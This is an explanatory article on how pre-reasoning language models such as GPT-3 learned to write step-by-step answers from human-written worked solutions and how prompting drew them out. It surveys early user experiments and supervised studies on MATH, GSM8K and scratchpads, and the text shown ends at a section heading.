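# Chain-of-thought in language models before reasoning training: how models learned step-by-step answers from human writing, and how prompts drew them out

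## What a language model does when it writes out steps

A chain of thought, or trace, is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Given the problem 27 × 14, a model can reply with only "378", which is called a direct answer. It can also write a chain of thought first, working out that 27 × 10 is 270 and 27 × 4 is 108, then adding the two to get 378.

Since 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning. But OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, was already giving users step-by-step answers in July 2020. The usual explanation is that GPT-3 and its successors learned to imitate people's written solutions, because their training text contained many worked problems. On this account, when a prompt resembles the start of a worked solution, the model continues with the kind of steps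 that would follow in such a text.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each, but models split words in other languages into more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Models also split long numbers, and different models split them differently.

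The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training consists of showing the model real text and correcting these numbers. At each position the developers' software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and takes the negative logarithm. The average over a text of *T* predictions is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

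$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

If the true next word is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53, and the correction is larger. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make the true token somewhat more probable in that context. This is supervised learning, because the model learns to reproduce given targets. Jurafsky and Martin call it self-supervised, because the targets come from the text itself and nobody has to label anything.

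The training loss weights every token equally. In a page of worked arithmetic, an intermediate result such as "270" counts as much as the final answer, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the arithmetic is right. To do well on such text, a model has to learn to predict the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

To generate text, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable tokens more likely to be picked. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. In the limit of zero temperature, the software always picks the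 most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Training differs from writing in a way that matters a good deal for chains of thought. During training, the model always predicts the next word from the true preceding text. Even if it predicts a word badly, the software supplies the correct one before the model predicts the next. When the model writes, the software has no correct text to supply, so the model's input is the prompt plus whatever it has produced so far, including any mistakes.

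### 27 × 14, with and without steps

Suppose the prompt is "27 × 14 =" and the model treats a three-digit number as a single token. To answer directly, it has to make 378 the most probable next token in one run of the network, which has a fixed number of layers. The largest GPT-3 model, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), uses the same 96 layers for each token whether the problem is 2 × 3 or 27 × 14. Any multiplication has to happen within those layers. A model that writes numbers digit by digit is hardly better off, because it must produce the leading 3 before it has written anything that the 3 depends on.

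When the model writes out steps, a new number has to appear at three points. The table shows the text at each one. The last column describes what a person would do there; a network may do something else internally.

| Text so far | Next number | What a person would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 × 14 = 27 × 10 + 27 × 4. 27 × 10 = | 270 | add a zero |
| … 27 × 10 = 270. 27 × 4 = | 108 | one small multiplication |
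| … 27 × 4 = 108. 270 + 108 = | 378 | one addition, with no carrying |

By the third row, the model only has to complete "270 + 108 =", using two numbers it wrote itself, rather than do a two-digit multiplication. If *q* is the question and *z* is the trace, the direct answer depends on p(378 | *q*) and the stepped answer on p(378 | *q*, *z*). The weights are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that the model has added the trace to the text it conditions on.

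An error makes the dependence easier to see. Suppose the model samples 118 by mistake in the second row. The text then continues with "270 + 118 =", and the most likely next number is 388, which is the correct sum but the wrong answer to the problem. The generation loop can't delete tokens, so even if the model writes a correction later, the 118 stays in its input.

The loop makes 270 and 108 available when the model predicts the answer, so they can affect it. How much they do in a given model has to be tested, because the network might have reached 378 without using the steps it wrote out.

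In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. The first advantage they listed is that a problem that needs more steps gets more computation, because the network runs again for each further token. They acknowledged that these steps resemble a solution and could be called one, but they chose "chain of thought" because the steps mimic "a step-by-step thought process" and because solutions and explanations in earlier research typically came after the answer. The order matters because the model generates each token from the ones before it, so steps written after the answer can't change it.

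### Base models, instruction tuning and prompts

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, as GPT-3 was when OpenAI introduced it in 2020. Base models continue text, so they sometimes respond oddly to requests. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early example in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The output is useless as a reply, but it is a reasonable prediction because lists of exercises tend to follow one instruction with another.

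According to the textbook, a base model answers questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the token "Charles" is likely, and after "Charles" the token "Darwin" is. The imitation account of chains of thought applies the same reasoning to mathematics. If problems in the training text often come with their working, then working is a probable continuation of a problem. But a problem may also be followed by only its answer, or by the next problem, so what the model writes depends largely on which continuation the prompt makes most likely.

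Developers can make a model less dependent on such cues with instruction tuning, which is further supervised training on example requests and good replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the loss counts only the tokens of the reply. Companies usually follow this with preference alignment, in which people or other models choose the better of two replies and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the chosen one. Whether an instruction-tuned model shows its working depends partly on whether the example replies did.

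Prompting does not change a model's weights. Researchers still use the terms that Brown and colleagues set out for two kinds of prompting. In few-shot prompting, the user puts some solved examples before the new question. For GPT-3 that typically meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives only the question or an instruction. For example, "What is 27 × 14?" is a zero-shot prompt, while three other multiplications with their answers, followed by "27 × 14 =", make a few-shot prompt. If those three answers include partial products, the prompt resembles a page on which partial products come next. The examples affect the model's answers only while they stay in its input.

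### Reasoning models and non-reasoning models

In everything so far, the training signal is text that already exists, apart from the preference stage. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses a different signal. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*, which documents a family of openly published models. The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer. The model samples its own reply, a fixed program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, and the reply earns a reward if the two match and nothing if they do not. Training then raises the probability of replies that earned the reward. Written out, the training looks for weights θ that maximise

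$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)\big]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the reply, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that reply. The check *v* returns a fixed positive number for a correct answer (Lambert and colleagues used 10) and zero otherwise. The second term, scaled by β, penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version, π_ref. The calculation uses no human-written solution. For 27 × 14, any reply that ends in 378 earns the full reward, whatever the lines above it contain.

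OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model to come out of large-scale training of this general kind. OpenAI's announcement of September 12, 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that the model was trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before responding, but does not explain how the reward was computed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, nonetheless counts o1 as the first demonstration of an RLVR model, in a review of 2025 excerpted by hsu.cy (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025, along with its weights and a technical report. According to that report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for the first version of the model, R1-Zero, depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reply kept to a set format, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

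A reasoning model usually means one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1. A non-reasoning model has not had that training. The names are a little misleading, because non-reasoning models can write out reasoning too. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested five families of models, including versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, none of which had had that training. When the prompt contained worked examples, the largest of these models wrote coherent steps and often reached the right answer that way. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts that people had been using for a couple of years. Either kind of model could write a short, tidy trace, although reinforcement learning tends to make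 traces much longer, with more checking.

The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly sharp. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of methods that other researchers had been publishing since 2022, in which a model learns from its own successful solutions. Their own Tülu 3 models are also hard to classify. They had RLVR on school mathematics, but the training prompts for those problems included worked examples to get the model to write steps, and replies were limited to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per reply, and later twice that. The definition above requires training to reason *at length*, so Tülu 3 counts as non-reasoning, even though it was trained with a reward on mathematics problems.

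Dates matter more to the imitation account than the borderline cases do. A base model from 2020 or 2022 cannot have learned to write steps from the output of o1 or DeepSeek-R1, since neither existed yet. A base model from 2025 or later could have, because its training text may include traces written by reasoning models.

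## The first step-by-step answers from GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and tested it on arithmetic, asking only for direct answers. A typical question was "What is 48 plus 76?", and the model had to produce exactly the right number. They generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten tasks. The table gives GPT-3's few-shot scores on six of the tasks, with the zero-shot scores reprinted in *A survey on GPT-3* (2022).

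| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 9.75% | 21.3% |

GPT-3 solved fewer than a third of problems like 27 × 14 (the multiplication row), even with solved examples in its prompt. It solved about one in five problems like 9 × (7 + 5) (the bottom row), though most people would find these easier than adding two three-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign of some robustness beyond single operations. But their test required the model to answer without first writing 7 + 5 = 12.

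The GPT-3 researchers also checked whether the model had memorized the answers. They found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and only 2 of their 2,000 subtractions. The search covered two ways of writing a problem on one line, so it would have missed problems set out in columns. Still, many of the wrong answers were off by a forgotten carry, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating rather than recalling answers.

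### Asking a character to explain

At first, OpenAI gave only selected people direct access to GPT-3. Others could use it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. Paying players had access to a version called Dragon, which was GPT-3 with some further training on text adventures. Both stages of training used next-token prediction and no reinforcement learning, but Dragon still differed slightly from the model that Brown and colleagues had tested.

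In July 2020 some players who posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, began giving sums to the game's characters. Alex Reisner described this in The Atlantic in April 2026, in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. According to Lara Translate's summary of his article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, the players asked a character to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step, and the model produced the right solution in the character's voice. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list kept by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, includes two of the characters: Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese fantasy series, and Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

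If one character in a story asks another to explain a sum, the next passage is more likely to be an explanation than a bare number, even when the character is a wolf deity with no obvious connection to arithmetic. According to Lara Translate, one of the 4chan posters had roughly this idea, that a model built on human language needs to be spoken to like a person. The guess is plausible and fits the imitation account well. The players had no particular reason to find out whether the character mattered or whether a plain request for an explanation would have worked as well.

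Twitter users posted similar experiments, including dialogues from AI Dungeon that a user called KaryoKleptid shared on July 17, 2020. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes these dialogues as getting GPT-3 to break maths problems into steps and to follow set procedures. One procedure was brute force, which meant trying candidate answers one after another and checking each. Another user, blixt, reported that it helped to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

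Gwern collected and promoted these finds. In *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), he wrote that early users had seen GPT-3 fail at simple arithmetic such as multiplication, and had then used a fictional dialogue to take it through the same kind of problem step by step. He advised turning a multi-step task into a dialogue or monologue that works through the steps, instead of asking only for the result. He thought a prompt was needed because people seldom show their working in ordinary text.

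### Robertson's list of numbers

The fullest transcript from that summer is in Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), which he posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Robertson, who also used AI Dungeon, wanted GPT-3 to add up a list recursively by taking off the first number, adding it to a running total, and repeating this with the rest of the list.

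Robertson first asked GPT-3 to propose a method, and told it that the answer would involve two steps. Its first proposal started from an empty list. Robertson asked whether this meant taking an item from an empty list, and GPT-3 replied, "Yes, exactly." When he asked how to do that, it replied that one couldn't. After more confusion about whether to split the list in two or perhaps three, Robertson asked whether an index of zero meant that he should take that item and split it off. GPT-3 replied, "Exactly!" Robertson ended up using this method, but he had stated it himself. GPT-3's agreement is weak evidence that it had worked out the method, because it had agreed just as readily about the empty list.

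Robertson carried out the method with two sessions of GPT-3. He primed one with a few lines showing how to separate the first digit of a list from the rest, and used the other to keep the total. His complete run on the list 9, 3, 4, 5 went as follows.

| List at this point | List session returned | Robertson's question to the adding session | Adding session returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 4, 5 | first digit 9; remainder 3, 4, 5 | total 0, next number 9 | 9 |
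| 3, 4, 5 | first digit 3; remainder 4, 5 | total 9, next number 3 | 12 |
| 4, 5 | first digit 4; remainder 5 | total 12, next number 4 | 16 |
| 5 | first digit 5 | total 16, next number 5 | 21 |

The answer is right. GPT-3 read digits off short lists and did four additions, none harder than 16 + 5. Robertson carried each number from one session to the other, chose the next question and decided when to stop. In programming terms, he acted as the loop that called GPT-3 as a function on each pass. Twice the model returned something that wasn't an answer, and he had it try again. The transcript also contains a stray remark calling it an "awesome idea" to build one's own program, which reads like a comment on an online tutorial.

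This falls short of a chain of thought because the intermediate totals affected later answers only when Robertson typed them back in.

I think Robertson's attempts at larger numbers are more revealing than his successes, because in those attempts GPT-3 had to manage some of the steps itself.

In the adding session, Robertson asked the model to add 455 and 38. In one run it only repeated an earlier question. In another it answered 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. Robertson replied that it hadn't, that 8 plus 5 is 13, and that the answer should be 493. The model then correctly wrote that carrying the 1 turns the 8 into a 9, but Robertson had already given it both the carry and the answer.

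GPT-3 then answered 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 correctly without showing any working. For 115 + 23 it wrote out steps, adding 1 and 2 and then carrying a 1 for no reason, and got 1241 instead of 138. These three sums from the transcript are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but they are a reason not to assume that steps helped from the beginning.

### How much the transcripts establish

A handful of transcripts is enough to show that GPT-3 could write relevant steps in 2020. Nobody had trained the model with rewards for correct reasoning, but its explanations sometimes led to the right number. It is much harder to tell from the transcripts how often this happened, or whether writing the steps made the right number more likely.

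People tend to post the conversations that went well. One commenter under Robertson's post expected the most popular examples to be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human had done. Robertson left errors in and said when he had retried, which was more careful than most. Another commenter recommended giving GPT-3 about four examples and then regenerating its reply to the next question until a good one appeared, which "might take a lot of rolls". The commenter suggested repeating this about three times.

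Retries alone can make a model look much better without improving it. GPT-3's few-shot accuracy on two-digit multiplication was 29.2%. If each attempt independently had that chance of being right, someone who allowed three attempts would see at least one correct answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.708³), and someone who allowed five would see one about 82% of the time. They would need to know the right answer already to know when to stop.

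Other readers had trouble repeating the results. One pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a muddled continuation that recommended a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson answered that nobody would get his exact results without copying his sessions, and that the reader had perhaps given up too soon. Both may be true, but then the outcome depended on how persistent the person asking was.

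A fair test would have given the same model the same problems with and without steps, fixed the number of attempts, and kept hints out of the prompt. The AI Dungeon transcripts can't be fairly compared with the scores from Brown and colleagues, because the model, the sampling settings and the questions all differed. Gwern's directory lists at least one attempt at a score, a 2020 item by Brockman whose title gives 69% on Word in Context, using a prompt in which one agent clarifies things for another. In that test, the model has to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing would get about 50%. The score doesn't show whether steps helped with arithmetic.

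### Reynolds and McDonell's method

In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell tried to turn what users had found into general advice. They credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid, but noted that both of their methods required a human to guide GPT-3 through each problem, which ruled out testing it on thousands of questions. They proposed that this guidance was unnecessary for many tasks, because GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems and a prompt only had to indicate that it should use one.

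They reasoned that because GPT-3 was trained to approximate how people write, a good prompt is one that a person would be likely to continue in the desired way. They added that the model's predictions cover the ways *any* person might continue, so a vague prompt can lead almost anywhere. A dialogue between a teacher and a student narrows the likely continuations because such conversations follow a familiar pattern. The 4chan players' characters may have worked for a similar reason.

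For questions with one right answer, they suggested openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They warned against letting the model answer early, because any reasoning after that would only rationalize the answer. Their solution for getting a final answer was to track the probability of the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is" as the model wrote, and to insert the phrase when that probability peaked.

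The examples they printed are less encouraging than the advice. One defines f(*x*) = *x* × *x* and asks for f(f(3)), which is 81. After the opening about splitting the problem into steps, GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3 × 3) = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. It then correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but again concluded that f(f(3)) is 27. This looks like the problem they had warned about, where the model states a wrong answer first and then makes its explanation fit. In another example, an analogy question from the SAT, the model wrote a sensible four-step plan but never applied it. In a third, it defined the words in the first answer choice, but it didn't reach a correct answer in any of the three.

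Reynolds and McDonell tested French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. With the GPT-3 version called Curie, a prompt consisting of little more than the two languages' names and colons scored 33.3 with no examples, while Brown and colleagues' format with ten examples scored 27.9. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned, and that the model may learn little from the examples themselves. With the smaller Babbage, however, the prompt without examples scored lower, at 23.5 against 25.1. Translation scores also can't show whether splitting a maths problem into steps improves the answer.

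### Related experiments on smaller models

In April 2020, before GPT-3 came out, Shwartz and colleagues published *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, which reported controlled experiments on a related idea using smaller models such as GPT-2. Before choosing an answer, the model generated questions like "What is the definition of …" and answered them itself, and the researchers added those answers to its input. The models did better with this extra text than without it on four of six commonsense benchmarks. Human judges did not always find the generated information useful, even when the model then answered correctly.

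Betz and colleagues tried something closer to reasoning in *Thinking Aloud*, in March 2021. They had GPT-2 elaborate on a deductive problem in its own words before answering. The elaborations that stayed most faithful to the problem raised accuracy by up to 24%. Their explanation was that GPT-2 picked its answer with a superficial rule of thumb, which the added text made more likely to succeed. Both experiments compared answers with and without text that the model had generated itself, which the AI Dungeon players had not done, though neither involved arithmetic or worked solutions.

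### Who was first

Gwern argues in *NN Inner Monologue* that users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's programming interface discovered the technique in July 2020, and that academic groups later "rediscovered" it under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". Reisner's headline goes further, with the claim that the gamers invented AI reasoning.

The players have a good claim to the first public observation of step-by-step arithmetic from GPT-3. Gwern's reading list runs from newest to oldest, and its order implies that the 4chan screenshots came just before KaryoKleptid's posts of July 17 and that Robertson came later. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and claimed only that he knew of no earlier implementation. According to Lara Translate, he is now a doctoral student at Stanford and remembers little about the episode.

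The wider idea predates GPT-3. The same reading list includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on training a program to solve algebra problems and explain the solutions. Later researchers also did not necessarily get the idea from earlier observations. Reynolds and McDonell plainly got it from the users they credited, but others could easily have thought of it themselves, because asking for the working is an ordinary thing to do with a maths problem.

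The gamers can't claim credit for measuring the effect of step-by-step answers. The self-talk paper reported controlled comparisons on commonsense questions before any of the July transcripts appeared, and Betz and colleagues reported them for deduction in 2021. In 2022, Wei and colleagues published the systematic comparison of worked examples in the prompts of very large models that made the method widely known.

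## Supervised learning from solutions that people wrote

According to the imitation account, GPT-3 could explain sums in July 2020 because it had learned to predict the text of worked solutions. The training loss on a single worked solution makes this claim more precise and shows where it might fail.

### The loss on a worked solution

Suppose a web page contains a question *x*, some steps *z* and an answer *y*. In the running example, *x* is "27 × 14", *z* gives the partial products 270 and 108, and *y* is 378. The probability the model gives to everything after the question is the probability of the steps times the probability of the answer once the steps are there. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

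$$-\log p(z, y \mid x) = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

Each term is a sum over tokens. Lowering −log p(*z* | *x*) makes the model more likely to write what people write after such a question, which includes writing out steps in the first place, splitting 14 into 10 and 4, and putting 270 after "27 × 10 =". Lowering −log p(*y* | *x*, *z*) makes the model better at producing the answer from the question and the finished steps, which here means adding two numbers.

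Since neither term rewards correct mathematics as such, a model's steps should tend to be right only to the extent that published solutions are.

On a new question the model has to sample *z* itself, so its chance of reaching the right answer *y* is

$$\sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. A model can be good at reading an answer off sound steps and still fail most problems because it seldom writes sound steps.

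Most researchers who train models on traces put the steps before the answer, according to *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Some put the answer first, which changes the loss to −log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*z* | *x*, *y*). The model then learns to answer directly and justify the answer afterwards. According to the survey, this gives faster replies and keeps mistakes in the steps from reaching the answer, but the model no longer breaks the problem down before answering.

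"Imitation" in this account means learning which texts are likely to follow which questions. This does not require storing the texts, but the formula allows it, since a model that had memorized every solution in its training data would have a very low loss. The account can explain what GPT-3 did only if the model also writes suitable steps for problems whose solutions were not in its training text, and only experiments can show whether it does.

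### Why models answered at once

The loss also determines how often a model shows its working. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the training texts resembling a given prompt continue with steps, and that the rest give only the answer. If the model gives steps a probability *s*, its average loss on that choice is

$$-r \log s - (1-r)\log(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *r*/*s* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*), so the loss is smallest when *s* = *r*. If 5% of such texts show working, a model minimizes its loss, at about 0.20, by giving steps a probability of 5%. A model that showed its working 95% of the time would have a loss of about 2.85.

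This calculation does not include accuracy. Suppose the model would get 90% of problems right with steps and 30% without. If it wrote steps 5% of the time, it would get 33% right overall. Writing steps every time would nearly triple its score, but next-token prediction does not train it to do that. Under greedy decoding, it might never write steps.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern speculates that a model such as GPT-3 or PaLM has no working memory apart from the text it writes, but that its training text rarely included intermediate results that people had written out. He suggests that the model therefore guesses the answer immediately.

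Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, similarly point out that writers leave most of their reasoning unstated, such as the steps between the lines of a proof. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, note that mathematics is a small fraction of online text.

These observations make the rarity explanation plausible, but they do not measure *r*. The relevant share is also the one among texts that resemble the prompt, which could be very different from the share across the web. A line such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:" looks like part of a quiz, and quizzes usually give answers without explanations. A student's question on a homework forum is much more likely to get an explanation. To check this, researchers would have to trace a model's behaviour to particular training texts, which they attempted only later.

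### Training models on solved problems

Researchers had begun to collect worked solutions for training before GPT-3 existed. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) put together about 104,500 multiple-choice algebra problems with explanations, which they called rationales. They first collected 34,202 problems from the kind of material that websites publish for people preparing for exams such as the GMAT and GRE. Crowd workers wrote the other 70,000 or so by choosing an existing problem and making up a similar one with a new rationale. So there were at least tens of thousands of worked solutions online, even if they were a small share of the text there.

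The dataset became known as AQuA. Its rationales averaged 106 tokens and its answers were single letters, so nearly all of the training loss came from the explanation. Ling and colleagues first trained standard neural networks on it, with no earlier training on general text. The networks scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, while guessing among the five options gives 20%. The most basic of them often skipped the mathematics and wrote only a short statement like "Answer should be D", because most rationales end with a similar statement.

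Ling and colleagues' own model scored 36.4%. It wrote its rationale by producing instructions for a program, which did the arithmetic. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations, such as dividing 120 slices by 10 slices per cake to get 12 cakes. The researchers couldn't get this method to work without the rationales, because far too many different programs lead to any given answer. The model's score is well above chance, though it is uncertain by about three points either way because the test had only 250 questions.

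A pretrained model starts with much that these networks lacked. Zelikman and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Rajani and colleagues used explanations written by people to train a pretrained language model to write an explanation before answering commonsense questions. It did better than a model trained directly on the answers.

In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC and AIME, each with a full step-by-step solution. They set aside 5,000 of the problems for testing. To teach models the basics first, they also assembled AMPS, a much larger collection with over 100,000 problems and solutions from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million problems generated by 100 Mathematica scripts. Of these scripts, 37 also generated steps, so programs designed by people wrote most of the worked solutions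 in AMPS.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on AMPS and then on MATH. In half the examples, the problem was followed by "Final Answer:" and only the answer, and in the other half by "Full Solution:" and all the steps. After training, the label alone determined whether the model showed its working, much as the account of *r* and *s* predicts.

The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights (usually called parameters), got 6.9% of the test problems right when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote out a solution first. The difference is about 80 problems out of 5,000, more than chance would easily produce. The solutions were usually on topic and in correct notation, but many steps did not follow from the ones before. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a "snowballing effect", in which an early mistake leads to more mistakes later in the text. *NN Inner Monologue* gives a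 simple model of this. If a solution needs five steps and each is right 90% of the time, the whole solution is right 59% of the time. If each step is right 50% of the time, the whole solution is right only 3% of the time.

Another of their tests comes close to measuring p(*y* | *x*, *z*) on its own. They gave a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 the whole human solution except the final answer, and it got only about 40% of the answers right. Some answers required more than copying the last line, so 100% was not a realistic target. Even so, the model was weak at using the steps and far weaker at producing them.

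Later in 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues) introduced GSM8K, an easier set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. OpenAI hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems with solutions, then worked with Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to get the rest. Writers were told to explain their work as much as possible, in their own style. GPT-3 suggested some of the questions, which writers could use or change, but people wrote the solutions. In a final check, workers disagreed on the answers to 1.7% of the problems.

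Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on these solutions with the same objective used in pretraining. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to output only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

One of their sample problems has a kennel with 3 German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 bulldogs, which each eat 3. It asks how much food the dogs need in a week. The 175-billion-parameter model wrote that the German Shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms and the bulldog 3 × 7 = 21, for a total of 56. The arithmetic is right and the layout is just like that of a human solution, but the model left out the number of dogs of each breed, so it missed the correct answer of 147 kilograms.

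Models can also keep getting better at solving problems after they stop getting better at predicting what people would write. As Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model through more passes over the data, its loss on unseen human solutions soon began to rise, while its accuracy kept improving. A Google team saw the same thing when it trained PaLM on MATH. Overconfidence explains part of this, because the loss rises sharply when a model gives a low probability to wording that a person happened to choose.

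### Learning from steps and writing them

The drop from 20.6% to 5.2% on GSM8K has more than one possible cause. The answer-only model did not write steps in the test, but it had also never seen any during this training. Perhaps training on steps teaches a model more, so that it would answer better even if it then wrote only the answer. The answer-only model also couldn't benefit from the calculator, because it wrote no equations. Cobbe and colleagues had added markings to the solutions so that software filled in the result whenever the model wrote an equation in the right format.

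Hendrycks and colleagues had separately tested whether training on solutions helped a model that answered directly, without writing out steps. They compared two versions of their largest GPT-2, one trained on both solutions and final answers and the other on final answers alone. The first scored 6.9% and the second 6.3%. They described this as a relative gain of 10%, but the difference is about 30 problems out of 5,000, which could be chance.

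In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to add numbers by writing intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the worked solution adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, giving 86. Models above a certain size learned to add numbers of up to eight digits this way, while models trained on sums and answers without the steps did not, even at the largest size in the experiment. On sums with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

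Nye and colleagues then took the models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad. So for addition, at least, the models benefited from the steps only when they wrote them out. But the further training may have erased some of what the models had learned, which makes the test less decisive than it looks.

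### Steps that programs wrote

Software, not people, wrote the solutions in Nye and colleagues' training data by applying fixed procedures, such as the long addition taught in schools, to random numbers. The training was still ordinary supervised learning on question, steps and answer. Training on the steps also helped with evaluating polynomials, such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1. An 8-billion-parameter model got 31.8% right when trained to give the value directly, and 50.7% when trained to list the value of each term in a scratchpad first.

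The results for Python programs were more mixed. The model had to predict what a short program returns, and its scratchpad listed each line as it was executed, along with the value of every variable after that line. The researchers counted a program as solved only if the model predicted the correct result for all three test inputs.

| Training data | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
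| 374 programming tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, plus 17,000 programs sampled from the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| The same again, plus traces of submitted programs and single-line examples | not tested | 26.6% |

With few examples, the scratchpad halved the score. A trace is much longer than an answer, so the model has many more chances to go wrong, as with MATH. With more traces, the scratchpad raised the score. A language model had written many of the programs, and some did not solve the original task, but their traces still helped because the Python interpreter correctly recorded what each program did.

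These experiments show that a model can learn to work in steps from any source that reliably includes them, not only from human explanations. They don't explain how GPT-3 learned to do this, because its training data included no scratchpads of this kind. GPT-3 most likely learned from text that people wrote. Nye and colleagues also started from models pretrained on web documents and dialogue, so human writing contributed to their results too.

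Familiarity with a format may also matter. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) gave Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming, three solved additions in its prompt. Writing out the column-by-column steps did not help when the numbers were written normally, but it helped a great deal when commas separated the digits and direct answers failed. They suggested that the model might have memorized how sums normally look. However, they tested only 100 pairs of numbers at each length and cautioned readers about some of the results.

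### Minerva and mathematical text from the web

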